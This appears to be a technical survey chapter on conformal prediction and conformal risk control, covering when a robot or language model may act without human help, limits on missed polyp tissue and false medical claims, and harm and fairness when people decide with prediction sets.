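These guarantees are averages over all tasks, including those in which a person made the decision. Suppose a robot handles 100 tasks with α = 0.15 and acts alone in 30 of them. If it is wrong in 15 of those 30 and gets correct help in the other 70, it succeeds in 85 tasks, which meets the guarantee even though half of the actions it took without help were wrong.

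In general, every wrong action that the robot takes alone is a miss, so the probability of such an action is at most α. Dividing by the probability of acting alone gives

Pr(wrong, given that the robot acts alone) ≤ α / Pr(the robot acts alone).

The bounds are 18%, 48% and 71% for the three simulated settings, where the robot acted alone in 82%, 31% and 21% of tasks, respectively. The bound for the kitchen robot is 45%. The food-sorting robot completed only 8% of its tasks without asking for help, so with α = 0.25 the bound for those tasks is above 100% and therefore uninformative.

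The true error rates may have been much lower, because some misses occur in sets with several options, where the person notices that the right action is missing and stops the robot. But a language model can be confidently wrong. In one kitchen task, the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer when there were two drawers. KnowNo kept only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had meant the other drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking.

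Drug discovery provides stronger evidence that such errors can be common. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis by Jin and Candès that treated a compound as promising when its prediction set contained only "active". With α = 0.01, more than 30% of those sets were wrong. If overall coverage was 99%, at most about 3% of the compounds had such sets, but those were the compounds a chemist would have pursued.

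For problems with two possible labels, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the exact error rate of single-label sets. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is, so if the overall miss rate is exactly α, the error rate is

(α − Pr(empty set)) / Pr(single-label set).

A user can estimate the error rate among single-label sets without knowing any true labels. If there are two possible labels, about 50 of 1,000 prediction sets at α = 0.05 should miss the true label. If 10 of the sets are empty and 400 contain a single label, the empty sets account for 10 of the misses, so about 40 of the 400 single-label sets are wrong, or 10%. With more than two labels, this calculation gives only an upper estimate, because larger sets can also miss. For split conformal prediction, the estimate also needs an allowance for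 chance in the calibration sample.

### Acting alone more often

Lowering α tightens the bound. If a robot acts alone in 30% of tasks, α would have to be 0.015 to limit errors to 5% of those tasks. But a lower α makes the prediction sets larger, so the robot would act alone less often and α would have to fall further.

Another way is to improve the model so that more sets contain a single option at the same α. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tunes a language model to do this. Training penalises the model when the right action is in the set but a wrong one also reaches the cutoff, and the cutoff is recomputed as the model changes. Calibrating the model after training gives the same guarantee as before. In a simulated grid world, the fine-tuned planner asked for help less often than planners trained in the usual way.

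One can also change the score. KnowNo aims for a small average set size, but Ren and colleagues suggested maximising the number of single-option sets instead. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this for classification, with a score that balances the two aims.

The error rate among single-option sets can rise as these sets become more common. Suppose that a robot with α = 0.15 acts alone in 30 of 100 tasks and is wrong in 3 of them. With a new score, it acts alone in 60 and is wrong in 12. The upper bound on its error rate when acting alone falls from 50% to 25%, but the actual rate doubles from 10% to 20%. Some of the new errors may be in tasks where a person would previously have stopped the robot.

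### Guaranteeing coverage among the selected cases

A designer who cares about unassisted actions would prefer a guarantee for those actions alone. Some guarantees sound similar but are weaker. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) criticises an earlier method for language models that may decline to answer, because it limits the probability that the model both answers and is wrong. A model that answers 10% of questions, all wrongly, would meet a limit of 10%. The paper instead targets the probability that an answer is correct when the model gives one.

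Calibrating by group, with the threshold taken only from calibration tasks in which the robot would have acted alone, breaks exchangeability because the calibration data help determine which tasks are in the group. The robot acts alone when its prediction set has one option, and that depends on a cutoff computed from those data.

Jin and Ren's method, JOMI, restores a fair comparison by swapping cases. It first makes an ordinary prediction set for the new case and checks whether the case meets the selection rule, such as "the set has one option". If it does, JOMI builds a second set as follows.

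1. Try each possible answer y for the new case. For each calibration case, swap the two, so that the new case with answer y joins the calibration data and the calibration case becomes the new one.
2. Recompute the cutoff and apply the selection rule again. If the rule selects the case that is now new, that calibration case joins the reference set for y.
3. Compute the usual conformal threshold from the scores of the reference cases alone, and keep y if its score is no higher.

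If y is the true answer, the rule would still have selected the new case's position had any of the reference cases been there instead. So, given that the new case was selected, it is equally likely to hold any rank among them, and the rank argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α among selected cases. The rule can be complicated, such as choosing the most promising drugs within a budget, but it must not depend on the order of the calibration data. The calibration cases and the new case must also be exchangeable, given the inputs of any other new cases.

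This guarantee requires more labelled data because it uses only the calibration tasks in which the robot acts alone. If the robot acts alone in 30% of tasks, 400 calibration tasks provide about 120 of these reference cases, and if it acts alone in 8%, they provide about 32. At α = 0.05, a finite threshold requires at least 19 reference cases.

Restoring coverage may also require larger sets. Jin and Ren predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care, with 3,000 patients for calibration, and selected patients whose prediction intervals were at most five days wide. Among the selected patients, the ordinary intervals missed the actual length of stay too often. JOMI brought coverage to the target by widening the intervals.

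JOMI may select a task because its first set has one option, then produce a second set with two, so the robot still has to ask for help. If the robot acts only when the second set also has one option, this is a further selection that the guarantee doesn't cover. The earlier bound applies here too. If 80% of the selected tasks keep a single option, the error rate among those tasks is at most α/0.8.

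A system that either gives one answer or declines doesn't need a prediction set. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) directly targets the error rate among the answers that a language model gives. A designer whose robot already has a fixed cutoff can check this rate on new labelled tasks drawn independently from the same distribution. If the robot acts alone on 59 of these tasks and makes no errors, its error rate when acting alone is below 5% with 95% confidence. Reaching 59 takes about 200 labelled tasks if the robot acts alone on 30% of them, and about 740 if it does so on 8%.

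## Limiting missed polyp tissue with conformal risk control

KnowNo treats every task as either a success or a failure, but many errors come in degrees. A polyp is a growth on the lining of the gut, and a segmentation model marks the pixels in an endoscope image that belong to one. Missing 10 pixels of a 2,000-pixel polyp does far less harm than missing 1,500, but coverage counts both as a miss. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends split conformal prediction to limit the average size of such errors instead of their frequency.

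The loss for one image is the fraction of its polyp pixels that the system leaves unmarked. The model estimates each pixel's probability of being polyp, and the system marks the pixels whose probability is at least 1 − λ. A larger λ is more cautious because it lowers this cutoff and the system marks more of the image. At λ = 1 the system marks every pixel, so the loss is zero.

### Calibrating the average loss

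For each setting λ, let R̂(λ) be the average loss over the n calibration images, and let B be the largest possible loss. Conformal risk control uses the smallest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If no setting meets this condition, the method uses the most cautious one. The left side of the condition is the average loss over all n + 1 images if the new image has the largest possible loss, B. For the polyps, B = 1, so with n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the average loss on the calibration images must be at most 0.0991, slightly below the target.

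The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next image is at most α. Apart from a technical condition on how the loss may jump, it needs four assumptions:

- The calibration images and the new image are exchangeable.
- No loss exceeds B.
- The loss is monotone, meaning that raising λ never increases the loss on any image.
- There is a safe setting, at which the loss on every image is at most α.

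The polyp loss meets the last three by construction. The proof compares the chosen λ with one that nobody could compute in practice.

1. Imagine knowing the losses of the new image too. Let λ′ be the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 images is at most α.
2. The value of λ′ doesn't depend on which of the n + 1 images is the new one, and exchangeability makes each of them equally likely to be it. The expected loss of the new image at λ′ is therefore the average over all n + 1, which is at most α.
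3. The actual rule replaces the new image's unknown loss with B. This makes the condition harder to meet, so the λ it chooses is at least as large as λ′.
4. A larger λ never increases the loss, so the expected loss at the chosen λ is also at most α.

Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case of conformal risk control in which the loss is 1 if the true outcome's score exceeds λ and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then the miss rate, and the condition becomes (number of misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, this allows nine misses, so λ is the 90th smallest score, as in the blood pressure example.

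The method isn't much more cautious than it has to be. If the images are independent draws, losses are never negative, and the loss has zero probability of jumping at any given λ, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). For 1,000 images and α = 0.1, the expected loss lies between 0.098 and 0.1. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the factor of 2 in this bound cannot be lowered for monotone losses in general, although a factor of 1 is enough for coverage.

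### The polyp experiment

Angelopoulos and colleagues pooled images from five public polyp collections and used PraNet, an existing segmentation model, to produce the pixel probabilities. They calibrated on 1,000 images with α = 0.1, measured the average loss on the other 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The mean risk was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114.

The mean is inside the predicted range. Results were even closer to their targets in three other tasks: 0.0996 for a target of 0.1 in listing the objects in photographs, 0.0499 for 0.05 in classifying images within a hierarchy, and 0.2996 for 0.3 in answering questions. In all these tests, random splitting made the calibration and evaluation examples exchangeable. A hospital with a different endoscope would have no assurance that its images were exchangeable with the calibration images (see "What happens to the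 guarantees when the data change").

The standard deviation shows how far a single calibration can be from the average. If the 1,000 results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of them were above 0.1. This is consistent with the guarantee, which, like marginal coverage, is an average over calibration samples.

Some of the variation came from measuring the risk on only 781 images. As a rough estimate from the two sample sizes, calibration alone would give the true risk a standard deviation of about 0.0075. The true risk would then be between 0.086 and 0.111 in about nine calibrations out of ten, so a hospital that calibrated on 1,000 images would not be far above the target even with an unlucky sample.

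### What an average loss can hide

An average loss of 0.1 could mean that 10% of every patient's polyp is missed, or that one patient in ten has the whole polyp missed and the others have none missed. The guarantee does not distinguish between these cases, but a doctor will still find a polyp after seeing 90% of it and may overlook one that is missed entirely.

The system probably missed large parts of some polyps and little of most others, because the variation in measured risk between splits implies that the losses on single images had a standard deviation of about 0.24. The standard deviation would be zero if every image had a loss of 0.1, and 0.3 if one image in ten had a loss of 1 and the rest had a loss of 0.

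Limiting the average loss also limits bad cases to some extent. If the average is at most 0.1, at most one image in five can have a loss of 0.5 or more. A hospital that wants a stricter limit can calibrate for it directly, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show. It chooses a limit t for a single image and replaces the loss with one that is 1 when the missed fraction exceeds t and 0 otherwise. The new loss is still monotone, so the same rule applies. α becomes the tolerated share of images above the limit, which in effect limits a quantile of the original loss. With t = 0.5, α = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the method chooses the smallest λ at which the system misses more than half of the polyp in at most 49 calibration images.

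A quantile limit does not restrict how large the losses are on the worst 5% of images. One could restrict them by limiting a tail average, such as the average loss over the worst tenth of images (called conditional value at risk in finance). Snell and colleagues had already shown how to limit tail averages with high probability over the calibration sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether tail averages can be limited in expectation, as their method does for the ordinary average.

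Their rule allows a cautious version without modification. The hospital fixes a level, such as 0.3, before seeing the calibration data and defines the loss as the amount by which the missed fraction exceeds 0.3. If the average excess is at most 0.02, then the excess averages at most 0.2 over the worst tenth of images, so their average missed fraction is at most 0.5. A level other than 0.3 might have allowed a smaller λ, so this approach may be stricter than necessary.

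The hospital can also limit the average loss, the quantile and the tail together by calibrating λ separately for each and using the largest of the three values. All three guarantees still hold because a larger λ never increases any of these losses.

### Guarantees for a single calibration

Risk-controlling prediction sets (Bates et al., 2021) guard against unlucky calibration samples. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, the true risk at the chosen λ is at most α. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the true risk at every λ, then chooses the smallest λ for which the bound is below α both at that λ and at every more cautious setting.

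The simplest such bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the calibration average. With n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this adds 0.034, so the calibration average may be at most 0.066 instead of 0.0991. The system would have to mark more healthy tissue to meet this lower limit. But Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable losses possible. If the true risk varies as little between calibrations as the polyp experiment suggests, a calibration average of about 0.09 would be low enough, and bounds that use the observed variance could raise the limit part of the way from 0.066 to 0.09.

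The method needs no extra correction for checking many values of λ. The true risk never increases as λ rises, so the method can choose too small a λ only if the confidence bound is wrong at the point where the true risk crosses α. The probability of that is at most δ.

Learn Then Test, a related method, does not require monotone losses. For each candidate setting, it tests the hypothesis that the true risk exceeds α, and it corrects for the number of tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes has true risk at most α, so the user may choose any of them. If a hospital tests 100 settings with Hoeffding's inequality and divides δ equally among them, a setting passes only if its calibration average is at most 0.041. Better tests and corrections raise this threshold.

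### Very small risk levels

If the hospital wants an average loss of at most 1 in 10,000, the rule needs at least 9,999 calibration images when B = 1, because it requires B/(n + 1) ≤ α even if every calibration loss is zero. With fewer, it marks the whole image. The minimum number of calibration images rises in proportion to B.

No method that uses only the calibration losses can avoid this problem entirely. Suppose one image in 3,000 has a loss of 1 unless the system marks everything. A sample of 3,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no such image. A system that stops marking everything after a sample with no such images would have an expected loss of at least 0.37/3,000, or 1.2 in 10,000, which is above the target.

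High-probability methods need even more data. To show with 90% confidence that a loss of 1 occurs in at most one case in 10,000, a hospital needs about 23,000 cases without such a loss. For losses this rare, the hospital would have to add other evidence, such as knowledge of how the model fails, or choose a setting that is safe by design.

### Losses that can rise with caution

Marking the whole image makes the missed fraction zero but doesn't help the doctor. A hospital might therefore want to limit the false discovery rate, the average fraction of marked pixels that are not polyp. The cautious choice is then to mark fewer pixels, so a larger λ should raise the probability cutoff instead of lowering it.

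This loss is not monotone. Suppose the model gives its highest probabilities to 100 pixels of glare and slightly lower ones to 400 pixels of polyp. If the system marks all 500, the false fraction is 20%, but raising the cutoff until only the glare remains increases it to 100%. The last step of the proof fails for such a loss because the chosen λ is still at least as cautious as λ′ but may give a higher loss.

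Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the expected loss can then be arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the user chose. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, worked through an example in detail. The last of a list of settings is safe and always has zero loss. At each of the m others, every case has a loss of 1 with probability p, independently of all other cases and settings, and p is above α. If q is the probability that one of these bad settings has a low enough calibration average to pass, the expected loss on a new case is

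p · (1 − (1 − q)^m).

If n = 20, α = 0.2 and p = 0.5, a bad setting passes only if at most 3 of its 20 calibration losses are 1, which has a probability of 0.13%. With 100 bad settings, the chance that at least one passes is 12% and the expected loss is 0.06, well within the target. With 1,000 bad settings, the chance is 72% and the expected loss is 0.36. The more bad settings the rule searches, the more likely it is to find one that did well on the calibration data by luck.

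### Making the loss monotone

The oldest fix, also from Angelopoulos and colleagues, replaces each case's loss at λ with its highest loss at λ or any more cautious setting. The new loss is monotone, so the usual guarantee keeps its average at or below α. The original loss is never larger than the new one, so its average also stays at or below α.

This can be very wasteful. In the glare example, a cautious setting marks only glare, so its loss is 1. The altered loss is therefore 1 at every setting that marks the glare, including the one that marks all 400 polyp pixels with a false fraction of only 20%. If the model's most confident pixel is wrong in more than a tenth of images, the method can meet a target of 0.1 only by setting the cutoff so high that it marks nothing in many of those images.

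A less wasteful repair averages the unmodified losses, then chooses the smallest λ such that the calibration average is low enough there and at every more cautious setting. High losses over a range of cutoffs in one image then have little effect, because other images have theirs at different cutoffs. In 2022, however, Angelopoulos and colleagues could prove only that this method keeps the expected loss at or below α in the limit of unlimited calibration data. They did not know whether any guarantee held for finite samples.

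### Stability in place of monotonicity

Three papers from 2026 give finite-sample guarantees for non-monotone losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bases its guarantee on stability, which concerns how much a case's loss depends on whether that case helped to choose λ. The definition compares two average losses over n + 1 cases. For the first, λ is chosen from all the cases. For the second, each case is left out in turn, and its loss is computed with λ chosen from the rest. The procedure is β-stable if the second average exceeds the first by at most β in expectation. If the procedure is β-stable and the λ chosen from all n + 1 cases has an expected loss of at most α − β, the expected loss on a new case is at most α.

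Conformal risk control with a monotone loss has β = 0, so the original guarantee is a special case. For other losses, Angelopoulos derives limits on β under various conditions. One result covers losses that change by at most L per unit of λ. If the calibration average crosses α with a slope of at least s, then β is at most L/(s(n + 1)). The average must also stay clearly above α at all less cautious settings, because otherwise adding or removing one case could move the chosen λ far from its original value.

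These conditions are hard to check, so in his experiments Angelopoulos estimated β with the bootstrap. He drew new samples from the calibration data with replacement, measured how much leaving cases out raised the loss in each sample, and averaged the results. He then ran conformal risk control at a stricter level, α minus this estimate.

He tested the method on the false discovery rate of polyp pixels, again with PraNet and with 500 calibration images. The estimated β was about 0.00007, so the corrected and uncorrected methods gave almost identical results. Learn Then Test, with δ = 0.1, was more conservative. This case is very different from the example with 1,000 independent settings because each image has many pixels and the average loss changes gradually with the cutoff.

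Another of his applications is relevant to the robot that acts alone. Suppose a system answers only when its confidence exceeds λ, and the designer wants at most a fraction α of its answers to be wrong. Raising λ can increase this error rate, since a higher cutoff may remove mostly correct answers. Angelopoulos uses a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct one and α for no answer. The average loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among the answers is at most α.

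On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, he calibrated with 1,000 images and a target accuracy of 90%. The estimated β was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% with the uncorrected method and slightly above with the corrected one, while Learn Then Test answered fewer questions. The correction matters more if the system rarely answers, because an excess of 0.006 in the average loss adds 0.6 percentage points to the error rate if the system always answers, but 6 points if it answers only a tenth of the time.

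Angelopoulos has no proof that the bootstrap estimate is reliable. One reason for doubt is that a bootstrap sample contains duplicates, so when the procedure leaves out a case, a copy remains about 63% of the time and still influences λ. The estimate could therefore be too low, especially for an unstable procedure, where the correction is most needed.

### Paying for the number of settings

Aldirawi and colleagues avoid having to estimate stability by limiting the choice to a finite list of m settings. They assume independent draws, losses between 0 and B, and a final setting whose true average loss is at most α. The expected loss of ordinary conformal risk control is then at most α + D, where

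D = B√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

D depends on the number of settings only through its logarithm, so a longer list increases D only slightly. With 100 settings, D is 0.056 for 1,000 calibration cases and 0.018 for 10,000. A user can run the method at α − D to bring the expected loss down to α, provided that the final setting's true average loss is at most α − D.

Aldirawi and colleagues also constructed distributions for which the excess is of order √(ln m/n), so no general analysis of this rule can give a much better result. The required safety margin is large for small samples. With 1,000 cases, 100 settings and α = 0.1, the calibration average may be at most 0.043. The simple version of Learn Then Test described above allows 0.041 and guarantees the risk limit for 90% of calibrations, not just on average, so a hospital would lose little by choosing it.

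Their test on real data used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and a model that detects objects in them. The loss combined the share of objects missed with a penalty for reporting too many, and the target was 0.33. They calibrated on 2,500 images with 200 settings and repeated the test on 3,000 random splits.

| Method | Splits with measured risk above 0.33 | Average number of objects reported |
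|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control, uncorrected | about 48% | 5.1 |
| Each loss made monotone | about 2% | 12.6 |
| Run at α − D | about 1% | 8.7 |

The uncorrected method's mean risk was close to the target, despite the high percentage in the first row. A method that meets its target exactly on average will exceed it in about half of all splits, as happened with the polyps, where the loss was monotone. The low percentages for the other methods show that they were more cautious than a guarantee on the average loss requires. The corrected method also did not satisfy the conditions of its theorem. D is about 0.037 here, so the safest setting needed a true average loss of at most 0.293, but its measured loss was about 0.32.

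### False claims in medical answers

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a finite-sample guarantee for the repair that takes the average first. Its generalised conformal risk control starts at the most cautious setting and lowers λ as long as the calibration average, with B added for the new case, is at most α. It stops before the first violation, even if a lower λ would meet the condition again.

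The expected loss is at most α + Kε. Here K is the most any case's loss can change per unit of λ, and ε is an upper bound on the average change in the chosen λ when one calibration case replaces another. If K = 2 and ε = 0.001, the expected loss is at most α + 0.002.

The proof again treats the loss of the new case as known. Let λ* be the setting that the procedure would choose from all n + 1 cases. Any fixed setting at least as cautious as λ* has an average loss of at most α over these cases, because the procedure checked every such setting. The λ chosen in practice is also at least as cautious as λ*, but it isn't fixed, since it depends on which case is the new one. Stability limits this variation, and K converts it into a loss. A user who knows K can also lower the target enough to guarantee α itself, however unstable the procedure is.

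Prinster and colleagues tested the method on MedLFQA, a collection of medical questions from four sources. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. The system removes claims whose confidence score is below λ, so a larger λ is more cautious. The loss is the fraction of the remaining claims that are false, or zero if none remain. Earlier work had counted an answer as a failure if it kept any false claim. That loss is monotone, but it is the same whether one of twenty claims is false or all twenty are.

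They calibrated on 70% of the questions and tested on the rest, with 20 target levels from 0.5% to 10%, and averaged the results over 25 random splits. The false fraction was at or below the target at every level. The method kept at least as many true claims as Learn Then Test and the repair that makes each loss monotone, and often many more. Learn Then Test would be expected to keep fewer because its guarantee is stronger. The monotone losses are a fairer comparison because their guarantee is also for the expected loss. The method gains over them because it doesn't count one confident false claim against an answer at every lower cutoff.

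The bound α + Kε doesn't strictly apply to this experiment because the loss jumps whenever a claim drops out, and no finite K can account for that. For example, removing a true claim from an answer with two true claims and one false one raises the loss from 1/3 to 1/2. The evidence that the method works here is therefore the measured false fraction, not the theorem. The average loss over thousands of questions changes fairly smoothly because the jumps occur at different cutoffs, which probably explains the good result.

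The labels are a more serious weakness. A claim counts as false if GPT-3.5-Turbo found no support for it in the reference answer, and a language model wrote some of the reference answers too. The experiment therefore shows control of the rate of claims that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged unsupported, which could differ from the rate of medical errors. A wrong dose also counts the same as a wrong date, although a wrong dose could harm a patient who acts on it (see "People who decide with the help of prediction sets"). To reflect this difference, a designer would have to give dangerous claims a larger loss, which raises B and the number of calibration answers needed.

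## People who decide with the help of prediction sets

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that a person who sees a prediction set always picks the right option from it. People sometimes pick a wrong one. If a system has 95% coverage and people pick the true answer from 90% of the sets that contain it, they are right only 85.5% of the time. A set can also mislead someone who would have been right without it.

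In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) studied systems that require a person to choose a label from the prediction set. This rule means people don't have to learn when to trust the set. But when the set leaves out the true label, they have to give a wrong answer, even if they would have recognised the right one unaided. Straitouri and colleagues call it counterfactual harm when a person gets a case wrong with the system but would have got it right alone.

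Average accuracy can hide this kind of harm. In one cited study, doctors and nurses who used a Google tool that suggests possible skin conditions improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases. Even with that improvement, some patients' diagnoses could have gotten worse.

### Estimating harm from unaided answers

A person can judge an image for the first time only once, either with a prediction set or without one. Straitouri and colleagues start from answers that people gave alone and ask what those people would have answered with the system. An earlier definition of harm, by Richens and colleagues, starts from answers given with the system, so a hospital would have to use the system on patients, and perhaps harm some, to measure the harm it does.

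Working out what people would have answered requires an assumption about how they choose. Straitouri and colleagues consider two, both based on the idea that the true label is easier to find in a smaller set.

- Counterfactual monotonicity is about individuals. If a person picks the true label from a large set, the same person in the same circumstances would also pick it from a smaller set, made by removing some of the wrong labels.
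- Interventional monotonicity is about averages. For a given image, the probability that people pick the true label is at least as high with the smaller set as with the larger one.

An experimenter can test interventional monotonicity by giving some people the smaller set and others the larger one. Straitouri and colleagues had too few answers per image to do this for each image, so they grouped images with the same true label and similar difficulty. People were more accurate with smaller sets as long as the task wasn't too easy. Nobody can test counterfactual monotonicity, because it compares the answer a person gave with the answer they would have given if shown the other set.

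Under counterfactual monotonicity, a person who is right alone will also be right with any prediction set that contains the true label, because deciding alone is the same as choosing from a set of all the labels. A set therefore harms a person exactly when they would have been right alone and the set leaves out the true label. A designer can count these cases from people's unaided answers and the model's sets before anyone uses the system.

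Interventional monotonicity gives only a range, because a person who is right alone might still choose wrongly from a set that contains the true label. The frequency of harm lies between

Pr(right alone, true label left out)

and

Pr(right alone, true label left out) + Pr(wrong alone, true label in the set).

The second term is there because, on average, people make no more errors with a set that contains the true label than alone on the same images. This upper limit can be very loose. For example, a system that always shows every label causes no harm, but its upper limit equals the error rate of people working alone, about 23% for the hardest images in the experiments.

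### Limiting how often harm occurs

The system always shows the model's most probable label and adds every other label whose probability is at least 1 − λ. A larger λ is more cautious because it leaves the person more choice, and at λ = 1 the set contains every label. The loss is 1 if the person answered correctly without the system and the set leaves out the true label, which counts as harm, and 0 otherwise. Since this loss never increases with λ, conformal risk control applies unchanged. With 999 unaided answers and α = 0.01, it picks the smallest λ at which at most nine of them count as harm. The expected frequency of harm is then at most α, if counterfactual monotonicity holds.

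Ordinary coverage already limits harm under the same assumption, because every case of harm is also a miss. Calibrating for harm allows smaller sets, since it doesn't count misses on images the person would have got wrong anyway. If people would have been right in half of the missed cases, a harm limit of 5% allows a miss rate of 10%.

Under interventional monotonicity, Straitouri and colleagues control the upper limit instead. Its second term grows with λ, because larger sets contain the true label more often. They therefore divide α between the two terms and calibrate each separately, which gives a lowest and a highest acceptable λ. Sometimes no λ satisfies both. For one of their classifiers, VGG19, the upper limit on the hardest images was about 23% at every λ, so no λ could meet a target of 1% or 5%. A useful guarantee depends on the untestable assumption, and they advise caution about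 relying on it when the stakes are high.

### Accuracy against harm

Straitouri and colleagues used two collections of human answers. In the first, 145 people working alone gave 32,431 labels to noisy versions of 1,200 photographs, choosing among 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. The researchers combined these answers with five classifiers at three levels of noise, and used a statistical model of human choice to predict how accurate people would be with the sets. In the second collection, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers while choosing from sets based on VGG19, at the highest noise level. Their accuracy differed somewhat from the statistical model's predictions but followed the same trend.

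Straitouri and colleagues calibrated on 10% of the images and repeated each experiment 50 times. Every system that narrowed the choice caused some harm. The calibrated settings usually kept harm within the limit and were often more cautious than necessary. For the noisiest images, the most accurate setting caused harm in more than 1% of cases, so a designer with a limit of 1% would have to give up some accuracy. On the easier images, where people alone were right 86% or 90% of the time, there was hardly any trade-off.

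The figures for VGG19 on the noisiest images allow a rough estimate of the harm at λ = 0, where each set has one label and the person has to accept it. Accuracy rises from 77.1% for people alone to 84.6%. Given the upper limit of about 23%, this means the system corrects about 15 wrong answers and makes about 8 right ones wrong for every 100 images.

If these were diagnoses, a patient who didn't know which group they would fall into would have better odds with the system. The argument for limiting harm starts from the medical principle "first, do no harm". On this view, taking a correct diagnosis away from eight patients is worse than failing to correct eight wrong ones, so the benefit to the other 15 doesn't simply offset that harm. A hospital that accepts this view would also want to know how serious the eight errors are, but the method treats every wrong answer as equally harmful. Straitouri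 and colleagues note that their evidence comes from a single benchmark of noisy photographs and that the trade-off needs study in fields such as medical diagnosis.

### Unequal gains between groups

Limiting average harm doesn't ensure that everyone benefits equally. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this with 600 people whom they recruited online. The participants saw all possible labels along with the prediction set, and could choose one outside it. There were three tasks, with 200 people each:

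- naming the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, with 20 occupations and four age groups (younger, middle, older and unknown);
- naming the occupation of the subject of a short biography, with ten occupations and two genders;
- naming the emotion in a voice recording, with eight emotions and two genders.

For each task, 50 people worked without help and three groups of 50 each saw a different kind of prediction set, all aiming for 90% coverage. The first kind used a single conformal threshold, and the second used a separate threshold for each age group or gender to equalise coverage. The third had no conformal guarantee and included every label above a probability cutoff that fixed the average set size. After 20 practice rounds, each participant answered 50 questions and learned the correct answer after each one. Cresswell and colleagues paid a small bonus for every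 right answer.

They measured the benefit of the sets as an odds ratio, adjusted for question difficulty. A ratio of 1.34 means the odds of a right answer were 34% higher than without help. For someone who is right 70% of the time alone, this would raise accuracy to about 76%, while a ratio of 0.91 would lower it to about 68%.

| Task | Group | Single threshold | Threshold per group | Fixed average size |
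|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| Photographs | Middle | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| Photographs | Older | 1.08 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Photographs | Unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Biographies | Female | 1.46 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Biographies | Male | 1.63 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Recordings | Female | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Recordings | Male | 1.36 | 1.12 | 1.30 |

Nearly every group gained from the sets, but some gained more than others. Cresswell and colleagues call this inequality disparate impact and measure it by dividing the odds ratio of the group that gained most by that of the group that gained least. In all three tasks, disparate impact was higher when each group had its own threshold than when all groups shared one: 1.51 versus 1.26 for photographs, 1.33 versus 1.12 for biographies, and 1.28 versus 1.01 for recordings.

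Their explanation is that equal coverage requires larger sets for the group on which the model is less accurate, and larger sets help people less. For photographs, separate thresholds reduced the largest difference in coverage between age groups from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points but increased the largest difference in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. Older people were among the groups on which the model did worst, and participants seemed to do slightly worse on photographs of them with these sets than with no help.

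That last result could be due to chance. Only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs showed older people, so a participant would have seen about three among the 50 questions. Cresswell and colleagues also drew just ten selections of questions for each task, so the result depends on roughly 30 photographs of older people. They acknowledge that some of their figures for single groups aren't statistically significant, and consider the agreement between the three tasks more important. They registered the prediction before the experiment, so they couldn't have chosen it to fit the results. But if the two methods were equally fair, all three comparisons would still go in the predicted direction about one time in eight.

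### Whether equal set sizes would be fairer

Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for equal set sizes across groups, or equal shares of single-label sets, instead of equal coverage. In their data, differences in set size and in the share of single-label sets correlated closely with unequal gains between groups, while differences in coverage showed no clear relation to them. But none of their methods was designed to equalise set sizes, so the recommendation relies on a correlation across nine combinations of task and method.

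One of the nine is a clear exception. For biographies, the sets with a fixed average size differed by only 0.01 labels between women and men, yet the measure of disparate impact was 1.34. Separate thresholds gave about the same disparate impact with a size difference of 0.43 labels. Nearly equal sizes were not enough to make the gains equal.

Equalising set sizes could also do harm. Removing labels from the harder group's sets would make them leave out the true label more often. Adding labels to the easier group's sets would make the gains more equal, but mainly by reducing the help that group receives. Disparate impact measures only the difference between gains, so a system that helps nobody has a perfect score. A hospital would also have to check each group's accuracy.

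### What people do with a set

The effect of a prediction set also depends on how a person uses it, which a coverage guarantee does not specify. Hullman and colleagues draw on an earlier experiment from Hullman's group, in which people chose labels for images from about 1,000 options. Some participants said they chose a label first and then checked whether it was in the set. Others looked at the set first and considered the image with those labels in mind. The results also suggested that people may choose labels outside the set that are similar to those in it. A set that misses the true label can therefore still be useful. For example, a set containing three terrier breeds could help someone identify a dog of a fourth terrier breed.

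Clinicians interviewed in another study said they would check a prediction set to rule out conditions that make a treatment risky, such as one that could cause complications with a drug, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

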